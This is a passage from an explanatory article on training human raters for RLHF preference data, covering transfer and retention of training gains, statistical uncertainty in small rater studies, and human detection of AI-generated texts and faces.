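The team excluded R7, the only reviewer whose score fell and the one with the lowest score overall. The remaining six improved by 4.6 points on average, which the team took as confirmation that the calibration worked. With R7 included, the average gain is 3.8 points. Excluding a weak reviewer makes sense for building a good dataset, but it inflates the estimate of the workshop's effect.

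The missing control group is a bigger problem. According to the paper's appendix, the two rounds used different sets of items. Each turn of conversation produced 80 scores, so the 400 scores per reviewer in each round came from only five turns. If the five turns in the second round were easier, scores would have risen even without the workshop. The reviewers also had more practice by then.

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. The two reviewers who improved most were among the three lowest scorers in the first round, and a score that is low partly through bad luck tends to rise the next time. Even if all 400 scores were independent, the standard error of one reviewer's change (its typical error from chance) would be about 3 points, which is much larger than the gap between R4's +0.8 and R7's −0.9.

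A second group of reviewers who scored both sets without attending the workshop could have shown how much of the 3.8-point gain came from the workshop. If that group had improved by 3 points, the workshop would account for only 0.8 points. Half of each group would need to score the sets in reverse order, for the reason given earlier. Even then, the comparison wouldn't measure transfer, because both rounds used the same 20 attributes.

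### The transfer ratio and retention

Retention, the share of the immediate gain left at a later test, describes how well a gain lasts. A similar ratio describes how well it transfers:

transfer ratio = gain on the new type / gain on the taught type

A transfer ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative ratio means training made raters worse on the new type. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

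| Test | Trained raters | Control raters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught type, right after training | 78% | 69% | 9 |
| New type, right after training | 71% | 68% | 3 |
| Taught type, two weeks later | 74% | 69% | 5 |

The transfer ratio is 3/9, or 0.33, and retention is 5/9, or 0.56. These ratios would suggest that a third of the gain transferred and a little over half lasted two weeks, but whether the data support that conclusion depends on how many raters took part and how many items each judged.

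Suppose each group has 40 raters, each rater judges 50 items per test, and the raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points. Calculating the uncertainty of the gain on the new type then takes four steps.

1. A rater who is right 70% of the time will not get exactly 35 of 50 items right. The standard deviation from this kind of luck is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), about 6.5 points.
2. Together with the true differences between raters, the standard deviation of their scores is √(6² + 6.5²), about 8.8 points.
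3. The average of 40 raters has a standard error of 8.8/√40, about 1.4 points.
4. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4 × √2, about 2 points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so although the measured gain is 3 points, the true gain could be anywhere from about −1 to 7. Training may have slightly harmed raters' performance on the new type, had no effect on it, or carried over most of its benefit.

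The transfer ratio is even less certain, because its denominator is also an estimate. The gain of 9 points could be anywhere from about 5 to 13. Dividing 3 by 5 gives 0.6, and dividing 3 by 13 gives 0.23, before allowing for any error in the 3. Fieller's method, a standard one for ratios, accounts for both errors. If they are independent, the 95% interval is about −0.1 to 0.9 for the transfer ratio and about 0.1 to 1.2 for the retention ratio.

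Using the same raters in both tests narrows the intervals somewhat. If the trained group happens to contain stronger raters, they raise both gains, and part of the error cancels in the ratio. In the best case, where raters differ by the same amounts on both tests, the intervals narrow to about −0.1 to 0.7 for transfer and 0.15 to 1.0 for retention. Even then, we couldn't tell from an experiment of this size whether raters forgot almost everything or nothing.

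The difference between the gains gives a clearer answer than their ratio. The gain on the new type is 6 points smaller than on the taught type, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 11.5 points if the errors are independent. This is some evidence that the gain shrank on the new type, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

A transfer ratio also doesn't account for how much room there was to improve. If experts score 90% on the taught type but only 72% on the new one, the trained raters gained 9 of 21 available percentage points on the taught type and 3 of 4 on the new one. A ratio of 0.33 would then make the training look much less transferable than it was. A report should therefore give the accuracy of both groups and the experts on every test, alongside the ratios.

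### Raters and items are both samples

The 50 items are a sample of all the comparisons the company could have used, just as the 40 raters are a sample of the people it could have hired, but the calculation so far treats the items as the only ones of interest. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe how often psychologists do the same. A memory researcher, for example, might average each participant's score over a list of words and compare the averages. This analysis accounts for variation among participants but not among words, so researchers report too many effects that may disappear when somebody repeats the experiment with a new list.

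The remedy is a mixed model, which estimates the variation between raters and between items together. For this design it could take the form

y_ij = m + (g/2) × c_i + r_i + t_j + (u_j/2) × c_i + e_ij

y_ij is 1 if rater i answers item j correctly and 0 otherwise, m is the average accuracy, and g is the gain. The code c_i is +1 for a trained rater and −1 for a control rater. The term r_i is how good rater i is, and t_j is how easy item j is. u_j is how much more or less training helps on item j than on average, and e_ij is whatever remains. Because each answer is either right or wrong, an analyst would normally fit a logistic version. The data file needs one row per judgment, not one average per rater.

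If both groups judge the same items, differences in item difficulty cancel out of the gain, but differences in how much training helps on each item remain. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, they add an error of 10/√50, or about 1.4 points, over 50 items. This raises the standard error from 2 points to about 2.4 and widens the interval for the 3-point gain to about −2 to 8.

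Hiring more raters can't remove the error that comes from the items. Even with an unlimited number of raters, an experiment with 50 items would detect a true gain of 3 points only about 56% of the time. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* explains that the usual methods for choosing a sample size fail in such cases because they assume the items contribute no random variation.

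A better design gives each rater a random 50 items from a larger pool. With a pool of 200, the error from the items falls to about 0.7 points, and about 240 raters per group, six times as many as in the example, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. Transfer gains are likely to be smaller than gains on the taught type, so an experiment large enough to show that training works can easily be too small to show whether it transfers.

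The comparison types are also a sample. A test of medical answers measures transfer only to medical answers, no matter how many items it contains. To support a claim about transfer in general, a test must include several new comparison types.

### When there is no gold answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference data usually has no true answers, because people can legitimately prefer different responses. This is a fair objection to using gold comparisons for questions of taste. It is weaker where the company has set a criterion such as accuracy, though even there gold comparisons mostly cover the clear cases.

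Liu and colleagues propose ways of checking raters without a key. In their model, a rater judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The company wants to estimate η, and the obvious method is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is

(1 + c × η) / 2

where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first response, and q is the chance that the expert does.

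If p and q are both 80% on every comparison, c is 0.36. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 68% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of comparisons agrees 64% of the time, and one who always guesses agrees 50% of the time. Telling 68% from 64% takes many comparisons. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three preference datasets, a company would have to check 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to reach a reasonable error rate, even under optimistic assumptions. It would need far fewer on a fourth dataset, where most comparisons had a clear winner.

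They recommend showing raters some comparisons twice instead. The chance that a rater gives the same answer both times is

½ + η × (1 − δ) / 2

where δ measures how unstable a careful rater's choices are. As long as δ is small, repeated items provide more information about η than an expert's judgments do, and the company doesn't have to pay the expert.

However, δ is unknown. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated comparisons after three days gave the same answer 68% of the time, which makes η × (1 − δ) equal to 0.36. The same repeat rate would result if they were careful on only 36% of the comparisons and perfectly stable on those, or if they were careful every time and δ was 0.64.

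In this model, η also measures care, not correctness. If training made a rater who always picks the longer summary always pick the accurate one instead, it would be a complete success, but the repeat rate wouldn't change. Something similar happened in Davis (2014), a dissertation on scoring spoken English tests. Before training, the raters were already as consistent with themselves as working examiners usually are, but training still brought their scores closer to the reference scores.

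Agreement between raters has a similar weakness, because it can rise when raters become more accurate but also when they all adopt the same wrong rule. If two raters make their mistakes independently, they agree on 57% of comparisons when each is right 69% of the time, and on 66% when each is right 78% of the time. But among the personnel raters that McCusker and Hauenstein studied, instruction increased agreement without improving accuracy.

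A company can also check how well a rater's choices fit a preference model trained on other people's choices. This can identify someone who clicks at random, but it can also penalise a rater whose judgement has improved. Suppose 60% of untrained raters prefer a padded summary to an accurate one, and a model trained on their choices gives the accurate summary a 40% chance of being chosen. A common measure of misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. A newly trained rater who picks the accurate summary gets a misfit of 0.92, while an untrained rater who picks the padded one gets 0.51, so the untrained rater scores better.

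## Transfer to a new kind of comparison

A preference model assumes that raters choose in a certain way, but real raters may not. Developers can look for a model that describes people better, or train people to choose as the existing one assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) tried the training in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, raters learned a criterion on one task and applied it to another. This is probably the most direct test of transfer in preference raters so far, but the raters compared the movements of a vehicle on a grid rather than texts.

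### Partial return and regret

In each comparison, the rater saw two short paths, usually of three moves, that a delivery van could take from the same square. Raters knew how many points everything on the map was worth, but that still left two ways to judge a path. Its partial return is the sum of the points along it. Its regret is the number of points it gives away compared with the best route from the starting square. On a grid where every move has a predictable result,

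regret = best total from the start − (points on the path + best total from its last square)

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the goal adds 50, and the goal is 5 moves away. The best total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. One path goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and the other goes three moves towards it and collects none. For simplicity, assume there are no coins on the way back.

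| Path | Partial return | Best total from the last square | Sum of the two | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, two coins | −1 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 41 | 4 |
| Towards the goal, no coins | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 | 0 |

By partial return, the path with the coins is better. By regret, the path towards the goal is better, because it gives nothing away.

Either quantity can serve as the score in the logistic formula, with a minus sign on regret because less is better. The formula predicts that 88% of raters will pick the coins if they go by partial return, and that 98% will pick the path towards the goal if they go by regret. If raters go by regret and the developer assumes partial return, training can produce a reward model with the wrong values, for example one that gives points to squares near the goal that are worth nothing in themselves.

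### Teaching on one grid and testing on another

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited raters on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group learned partial return, another learned regret, and a control group learned only how the game works. Each group ended up with 10 raters.

The trained raters steered the van themselves and watched the relevant numbers change. They then calculated those numbers for a few paths and learned whether they were right. The screens showed partial return as the "score so far". In place of regret, they showed the "biggest possible final score", which is the sum in the fourth column above and ranks two paths from the same square exactly as regret does. The raters judged six comparisons without guidance, went through a detailed example, and judged 12 more with explanations of the right answers. They were also warned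 against the rival criterion. The two criteria disagreed on some of the practice comparisons, which therefore served as counterexamples.

Every rater then judged 50 comparisons without feedback, on a map that the practice comparisons had not used. The points determine which path has the higher partial return or the lower regret, so these were gold comparisons.

The transfer experiment also had 10 raters per group and used the same training, but the test used a different grid, where a spaceship had to reach the Earth. The spaceship lost 5 points for an ordinary move and 15 for a move through an asteroid field, and gained 3 for a gold nugget. All three groups learned these rules before the test. The criteria stayed the same, but raters had to redo the sums with the new numbers. In the example, the path away from the goal would now have a partial return of −9 and a regret of 24, and the path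 towards it would have a partial return of −15 and a regret of 0.

The table shows how often raters' choices matched each criterion.

| Test | Criterion | Control raters | Trained raters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery grid | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | 21.8 |
| Delivery grid | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | 6.6 |
| Space grid | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | 26.3 |
| Space grid | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.3 |

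The transfer ratio is about 1.2 for partial return and about zero for regret. Cross-entropy, which averages the last section's logarithmic measure of misfit over all choices, follows the same pattern. On the delivery grid, it was lower in the trained groups than in the control group for both criteria (p < 0.01). On the space grid, it was significantly lower only for partial return. For regret, it was slightly but not significantly higher than in the control group.

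Trained raters spent about twice as long on the study as control raters, so they had more practice with the game. The extra practice can't explain the result for partial return. Practice should make people better at reaching the goal, but on both grids the partial-return group's choices fitted regret less well than the control group's did. Practice could explain some of the 6.6-point gain for regret, because someone who understands the game better will more easily notice which path leads to the goal.

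The partial-return group followed its rule without fully agreeing with it. On the delivery grid, these raters put their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while the regret group put its agreement with its own rule at 6.3. Training can evidently change people's choices even when they have doubts about the rule.

### How much the wording contributed

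The groups also answered different questions. Control raters were asked which path they preferred, while trained raters were asked which had the highest score so far or the highest "biggest possible final score". Every test question reminded the trained raters of their criterion, so the gains combine the effects of the training and the question wording.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the effect of question wording alone on the delivery grid, with nine raters per group and no training in either criterion. Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" raised the match with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%. This was nearly half the gain from training, though the question was vaguer than the one the trained raters saw. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" barely changed the match with regret, from 69.9% to 68.7%.

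Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels with random exits, so that a good decision could end badly. Regret then differs from another criterion, the change in the van's prospects by the end of the path, because that change includes luck. A question meant to favour the change in prospects raised the match with it only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could be chance, but significantly improved the fit with regret. The question meant to favour regret lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, which could also be chance.

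The researchers also showed raters each path's partial return or regret, with about 40 raters per group, without telling them to use the numbers. The match rose from 48.6% to 75.3% for partial return and from 55.9% to 75.8% for regret. The trained raters on the delivery grid reached almost the same percentages without seeing the numbers, although they judged a different set of comparisons. Developers can't display these numbers in practice, because they would have to know already the rewards they are trying to learn.

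### Ten raters or 500 choices

Each group in the training experiments had only 10 people, who together made up to 500 choices. To compare the groups' cross-entropy, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between matched observations and adds up the ranks. With 10 matched raters, the ranks run from 1 to 10 and can't add up to more than 55. They report sums of 6,366 for partial return and 12,083 for regret on the delivery grid, so they treated each comparison, not each rater, as a separate observation.

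One person's choices tend to resemble each other. If a single rater misunderstood the rule and matched it 30% of the time instead of 80%, the group's average would fall by 5 points, and the test would count this one misunderstanding as 50 independent pieces of evidence. A very small p-value is therefore weak evidence about whether 10 other raters would respond to the training in the same way.

The method from the last section roughly estimates the uncertainty with raters as the unit of analysis. If the raters' true accuracies again have a standard deviation of 6 points, a gain measured with 10 raters per group has a standard error of about 4 points.

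| Test | Criterion | Gain in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery grid | Partial return | 21.8 | 14 to 30 |
| Delivery grid | Regret | 6.6 | −1 to 15 |
| Space grid | Partial return | 26.3 | 18 to 34 |
| Space grid | Regret | −0.3 | −8 to 8 |

The gains for partial return are far too large to be due to chance, even if the standard deviation between raters were 15 points. Regret training may not have produced a real gain even on the delivery grid. Its measured gain fell from 6.6 points there to −0.3 on the new grid, but the interval for that drop runs from about −4 to 18 points, so this experiment can't show that regret training worked less well on the new grid.

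The study's p-values for accuracy also don't fit its percentages. An appendix gives p = 0.049 for the 26-point gain on the space grid and p = 0.0025 for the 6.6-point gain on the delivery grid. With nearly 500 choices per group, the same kind of test would give p far below 0.001 for the larger gain and about 0.02 for the smaller one. The researchers have published their data, and each control rater judged the same comparisons as one rater in each trained group, so anyone could repeat the analysis with raters as the unit. Ten matched pairs can be enough to detect a large effect, since p would be 0.002 if all 10 differences were in the same direction.

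The researchers also replaced raters who scored too low on a survey about the rules, or who ever preferred a path that ended in the worst possible outcome to one that didn't. In the delivery-grid experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. These groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance. But dropping more people could have left the control group with raters who understood the game better, in which case the measured gain for the regret group is too low.

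### Why the regret training may not have transferred

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired the raters. After the test on the space grid, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The regret group also rated its ability to work out the right quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences had p-values below 0.05, and neither appeared in the delivery-grid experiment, where the regret group did seem to benefit from training.

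The survey supports difficulty better than fatigue as an explanation, since 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. Computing partial return only requires adding three numbers. Computing regret also requires finding the best route from the last square of each path, which is harder on an unfamiliar map with new costs. The survey can't confirm either explanation, because it compares the two trained groups with each other and doesn't show whether the raters who struggled most were also the least accurate.

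If difficulty was the reason, the raters may have remembered the criterion but lacked the skill to apply it. The same could happen with texts. A rater who has learned to check every claim in a summary against the forum post may try to check a medical answer just as carefully, but not know whether the stated dose is right.

The researchers' other explanation is that regret training had little left to improve, because untrained raters already tended to choose by regret. Control raters' choices matched regret 72.9% of the time on the space grid, and trained raters on the delivery grid reached only 75.4%. If training can't raise the rate much beyond that, there were only about 2.5 points left to gain, far too few to detect with 10 raters per group. But the ceiling on the space grid is unknown, and the partial-return group matched its own criterion 86.3% of the time there.

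### Rewards learned from the choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used the choices to train reward models, which in this study are lists of estimated point values for the things on the map. They divided each group's choices into sets of equal size, learned a list from each set, and calculated how a vehicle would drive to earn as many points as possible under that list. They called the driving near-optimal if its score in true points was more than 90% of the way from the score for random driving to the best possible score.

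On the delivery grid, when the researchers used the regret formula for learning, the regret group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. When they used the partial-return formula, the choices of raters trained in partial return did worse than the control group's, even though the trained raters had followed partial return much more closely.

The likely reason is that, under partial return, choices between equally long paths can't reveal an error that is the same for every move. Suppose the estimated value of every move is 2 points too high, so that moving earns 1 point instead of costing 1. Two three-move paths would each gain 6 points, and the predicted probabilities of choosing them would stay the same. But a van that earns a point per move would score highest by driving around forever and never reaching the goal.

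Only comparisons in which one path ends early can determine the value of a move. The set of 500 comparisons contained 72 of these, but the researchers had generated most paths from random moves and suspected that important cases were missing. They added 50 comparisons in which one path reached the goal early, and calculated the answers from the true points. Learning from each of the three groups' choices with the partial-return formula then led to near-optimal driving more often, at every size of training set. This supports their explanation, and the choice of comparisons mattered more here than how well the raters followed the criterion. However, a developer would have to get the added answers from raters.

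On the space grid, both trained groups' choices produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. This is odd for the regret group, because training hadn't brought its choices any closer to the criterion. The researchers take the result as evidence that training on one task can improve the rewards learned on another. But they judged the curves by eye, without a statistical test, and every point on a curve comes from reshuffling the choices of the same 10 people, so a few unusually good or bad raters could produce such a gap. They also conclude that all the training led to better rewards, which contradicts their own result for partial return on the delivery grid.

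### Texts and later sessions

The study doesn't include any comparisons of language-model answers. Most RLHF for language models treats each answer as a single decision, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between their criteria then largely disappears. They expect the method to be more useful for long tasks that take a model many steps. Accuracy in a summary is also a less definite criterion than a sum of points, so raters could find it harder to apply to a new kind of comparison.

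Both grids used the same criterion, so the study can't show whether learning to judge accuracy would help anyone judge politeness. The researchers also gave the test right after the training, in the same session, so they didn't measure retention.

### Training people to judge their own confidence

Calibration training offers older evidence on transfer between tasks. A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true. This skill differs from choosing the better of two outputs, since someone who can't tell true statements from false ones can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50%" every time if half the statements are true. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) measured the two skills separately and found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence.

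In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern, so the extra sessions seem to have added little transfer.

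*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training on general knowledge would help people in their own field. For each question, 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. The trained group then received charts of its results and advice on choosing wider ranges.

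The control group did just as well on petroleum engineering questions without the feedback, which suggests that the trained group's gain did not transfer. Before the feedback, the trained group's ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, they contained it 59% of the time for new general-knowledge questions and 50% of the time for petroleum engineering questions. The rise on petroleum engineering from the group's own first test was about half the 17-point rise on general knowledge.

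However, the researchers moved two trained participants who had failed a quiz on the feedback into this control group. Also, 72% of the control group had previously learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, and this difference could have hidden a real gain. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that transfer, if there was any, was far from complete. They describe a similar result by Adams and Adams (1961), who trained people on a series of tasks and found a smaller improvement on a task outside the training.

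In a more recent study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice found some benefit in real forecasts. They had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more demanding version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. However, the students could follow the game results during those weeks, so they could also have learned from making the forecasts.

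Babadimas and colleagues suggest that their participants didn't recognise that the lesson about general knowledge also applied to petroleum engineering, even though the questions had the same form. Hatgis-Kessell's trained raters didn't have that problem, because the question on the new grid named the criterion. A company could do the same by asking "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Which answer is better?", but raters would still need to know enough about medicine to judge the accuracy of a medical answer.

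## Transfer to new prompts and new models

Raters who have learned to choose accurate summaries may do worse when the summaries are of news articles or come from a newer model, even though the criterion is the same. Either what they learned works only on the material they trained on, or the new comparisons are harder for everyone.

### Harder comparisons or lost skill

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated how often raters choose the better output when outputs differ more or less in quality. They use the logistic formula, but multiply the gap in true quality between the two outputs, d, by a constant β that stands for the rater's ability:

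P(rater picks the better output) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

A rater with a β of zero guesses, and a rater with a very large β is almost always right.

Sun and colleagues then assume that one model writes both outputs and that their quality follows a bell curve. Accuracy, averaged over the resulting quality gaps, depends only on β² times the variance of the gap (the square of its standard deviation).

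| β² × variance of the gap | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 1 | 67.5% |

(The paper defines this number with the variance of a single output's quality. By its own formula, however, the percentages belong to the variance of the gap between two outputs, which is twice as large. The comparison between rows is the same either way.)

Suppose a newer model writes summaries that are more alike in quality, so that the variance of the quality gap between them shrinks to a fifth of what it was. The typical gap is then a little under half its former size, and a rater whose ability hasn't changed falls from 84.3% to 72.5%.

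Suppose training had raised the number from 4 to 10 on the old model's summaries. The formula gives these results for trained and untrained raters.

| Variance of the gap | Untrained raters | Trained raters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the old model | 77.8% | 84.3% | 6.5 |
| One fifth | 66.0% | 72.5% | 6.5 |
| One hundredth | 54.0% | 56.2% | 2.2 |

With one fifth of the variance, trained raters do worse on the new summaries than untrained raters did on the old ones. A company that tested only its trained raters might conclude that the training had worn off, but comparing them with a control group of untrained raters on the same new summaries would show that the gain was intact. If the training had taught raters to recognise only the old model's mistakes, both groups would score 66.0% on the new summaries.

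The last row is also a warning about control groups. When two summaries are almost equally good, even raters who remember all of their training can see little difference between them, so the gain from training shrinks for everyone.

The formula never predicts accuracy below 50%, but raters who share a wrong rule can do worse than guessing. That rule can also fail more often on a new model's responses.

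### Telling AI texts from human ones

No published experiment seems to have trained preference raters on one language model's outputs and then tested them on another's. The closest evidence comes from people learning to tell AI-made texts and images from human-made ones. This task differs from preference judgment because people judge who made something, not how good it is. It is still a useful stand-in because the right answer is known for certain and the material changes with every new generator.

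Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts of about 100 words each. They gave the language model GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text and asked it to continue in the same style. One text in each pair came from this continuation and the other from the rest of the original. Participants chose the text they thought a person had written, and reported which was easier to read and how confident they were. The researchers randomly assigned them either to learn the right answer after every pair or to see only their overall result at the end.

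People were right 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.4% without it. The difference grew during the session, as the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group but didn't clearly change in the other group. At that rate, someone who started at 50% would reach about 63% after ten trials. The actual trial-by-trial curve is much rougher, because each point rests on about 127 answers per group and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Milička and colleagues think the steep rise after the first trial may be noise, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half.

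Participants started with mistaken ideas about how AI writes. Without feedback, they did better when the AI text was more static (built more from nouns than verbs), more formal, more cohesive or more varied in topic than the human one. They presumably expected AI texts to have these features, and made mistakes when the human text fit that description better. Several people in this group were wrong so often that they must have been following a bad rule. The feedback group had no such people, and its accuracy no longer clearly depended on any of the four features.

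Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback corrected these beliefs about style, but their results support this only partly. The effect of static style was smaller with feedback, but the difference between the groups has a p-value of about 0.11. The estimates for formality are almost the same in both groups. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if it is equally strong in both.

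There is better evidence that feedback weakened, but did not eliminate, a mistaken belief about readability. Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that a person had written the easier text. When the human text seemed easier to read, the odds of a right answer were almost eight times as high without feedback and more than three times as high with it (p is about 0.02 for the difference). This result also shows that identifying AI text is far from judging preference, since someone who correctly identifies the AI text may well like it better.

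People who felt confident were right more often if they had received feedback than equally confident people who hadn't, although average confidence was about the same in both groups (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without, on a scale from 1 to 7). Without feedback, higher confidence went with lower accuracy, and people who chose 7 were right less than half the time. If the same holds for preferences, a company that records how strongly raters prefer an answer could find that untrained raters' strongest preferences are among their worst judgments.

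Each pair came from a different source text, often in a different genre, so what people learned on one text must have helped with others. That is some evidence of transfer to new prompts, although every genre in the test could also appear during the learning. The study didn't test transfer to a new model, because GPT-4o wrote all the AI texts. It also didn't test participants after the feedback stopped. The 65.1% is an average over early and late trials, and participants received feedback on all of them.

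### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

An older experiment measured how much harder a new model can make the task. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a machine had written a story, a news article or a recipe. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. On stories, accuracy fell from 62% to 48%. Different people judged each model's texts, so forgetting did not cause the drop.

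The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on the GPT-3 task, each with 130 new workers per type of text.

| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Written instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Three examples with explanations | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Three pairs with explanations | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only training with examples produced a significant gain overall, and no form of training produced a significant gain on any single type of text. The examples seem to have helped most with stories, but each worker judged only five texts, so the gain for each type of text has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between stories and news could be due to chance.

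The table doesn't test transfer between types of text, because workers who judged stories had seen example stories and those who judged recipes had seen example recipes. Only the written instructions were the same for everyone. Their general advice, to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style, had little effect.

The examples changed what workers paid attention to. In a sample of their explanations, the share of comments about a text's form fell from 47% to 33%, and the share about its content rose from 25% to 50%. Clark and colleagues consider content the better guide because GPT-3 already wrote fluently. But accuracy rose by only 5 points. Workers can evidently learn where to look and still miss the mistake. The same could happen to preference raters when a newer model makes fewer or subtler errors.

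### Faces and photographs

Studies of AI-made images make it easier to see how a training gain depends on the generator. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) used faces from two kinds of generator. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. The researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a training session or a short break halfway through the experiment. The training taught people to check each part of a face for faults such as distorted earrings or unnaturally smooth skin.

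| Faces judged after the training or break | Break | Training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a GAN | 24% | 63% | 39 |
| Made by a diffusion model | 93% | 95% | 2 |
| Real | 78% | 63% | −15 |
| All | 68% | 71% | 3 |

Training greatly improved recognition of the GAN faces but barely helped with the diffusion faces, which almost everyone already recognised as fake. It also made people call more real faces fake. The overall gain of 3 points depends on the test's mix of faces, which was half real, a quarter GAN and a quarter diffusion. At the same accuracy for each type of face, the gain would have been about 12 points if all the fakes had come from the GAN, but training would have lowered accuracy by about 6 points if they had all come from the diffusion model. These figures are rough because the test after the break included only four GAN faces and four diffusion faces, but training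 that helps with one generator's faces could clearly lower overall accuracy when the fakes come from another.

Training people to spot AI-generated images often makes them more suspicious of real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on GAN portraits by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, an expert spent 30 minutes showing 32 American intelligence analysts typical faults in images from diffusion models, such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%. Unlike in the Chen study, accuracy on real photographs rose too, by 14 points, and this was most of the improvement.

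That training included some real photographs and warned analysts against relying on any single cue, which may have kept them from becoming too suspicious. With only 32 people, though, the 95% interval for the gain on real photographs runs from 0.7 to 27.7 points. Half the analysts saw the two sets of images in reverse order, so easier images can't explain the overall gain. But there was no untrained group, so practice on the first 40 images could explain some of that gain.

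Practice alone may not help much, at least when the images are hard to classify. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people try to tell photographs from images made by the generator Midjourney in a difficult set. They were right 54% of the time and improved little over repeated attempts.

Separating better judgment from greater suspicion takes some care when people judge single images. Pairs avoid this problem because one image is always fake, and they resemble the comparisons that preference raters see. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used both formats with faces from the GAN StyleGAN3. Their training, which took about five minutes, pointed out faults in six artificial faces, gave feedback on practice with single faces, and then showed the faults again.

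In the task with pairs, untrained people from Prolific picked out the artificial face 42% of the time, and trained people 48%. Among super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, the figures were 54% and 64%. These differences suggest that practice on single faces can help with pairs. However, the researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

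With training, ordinary participants therefore went from below chance to roughly chance. The formula from Sun and colleagues can't describe the untrained group, because these people tended to judge the artificial faces more real than the real ones, rather than just failing to see a difference. Training removed most of that bias without teaching participants to identify the fakes reliably.

Gray and colleagues suspect that their task was harder than those of earlier studies because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than the older StyleGAN2. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Högemann and colleagues in which people recognised far fewer images from more advanced models. But a newer generator doesn't always make a harder test. According to Kamali and colleagues, the StyleGAN3 faces in Chen's study had more visible faults than the StyleGAN2 faces. The choice of images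 can affect a test's difficulty as much as the generator does, including when a company picks test items from a new model.

None of these studies of texts and images was designed to train people on one generator's output and test them on another's. Most also tested people in the same session as the training. One exception is a short programme for recognising AI-made faces. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that the programme was still effective 20 days later. Gray and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the work, describe its effect as large. This is encouraging evidence of retention, but people can remember a cue that newer generators no longer produce.

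### Why cues expire

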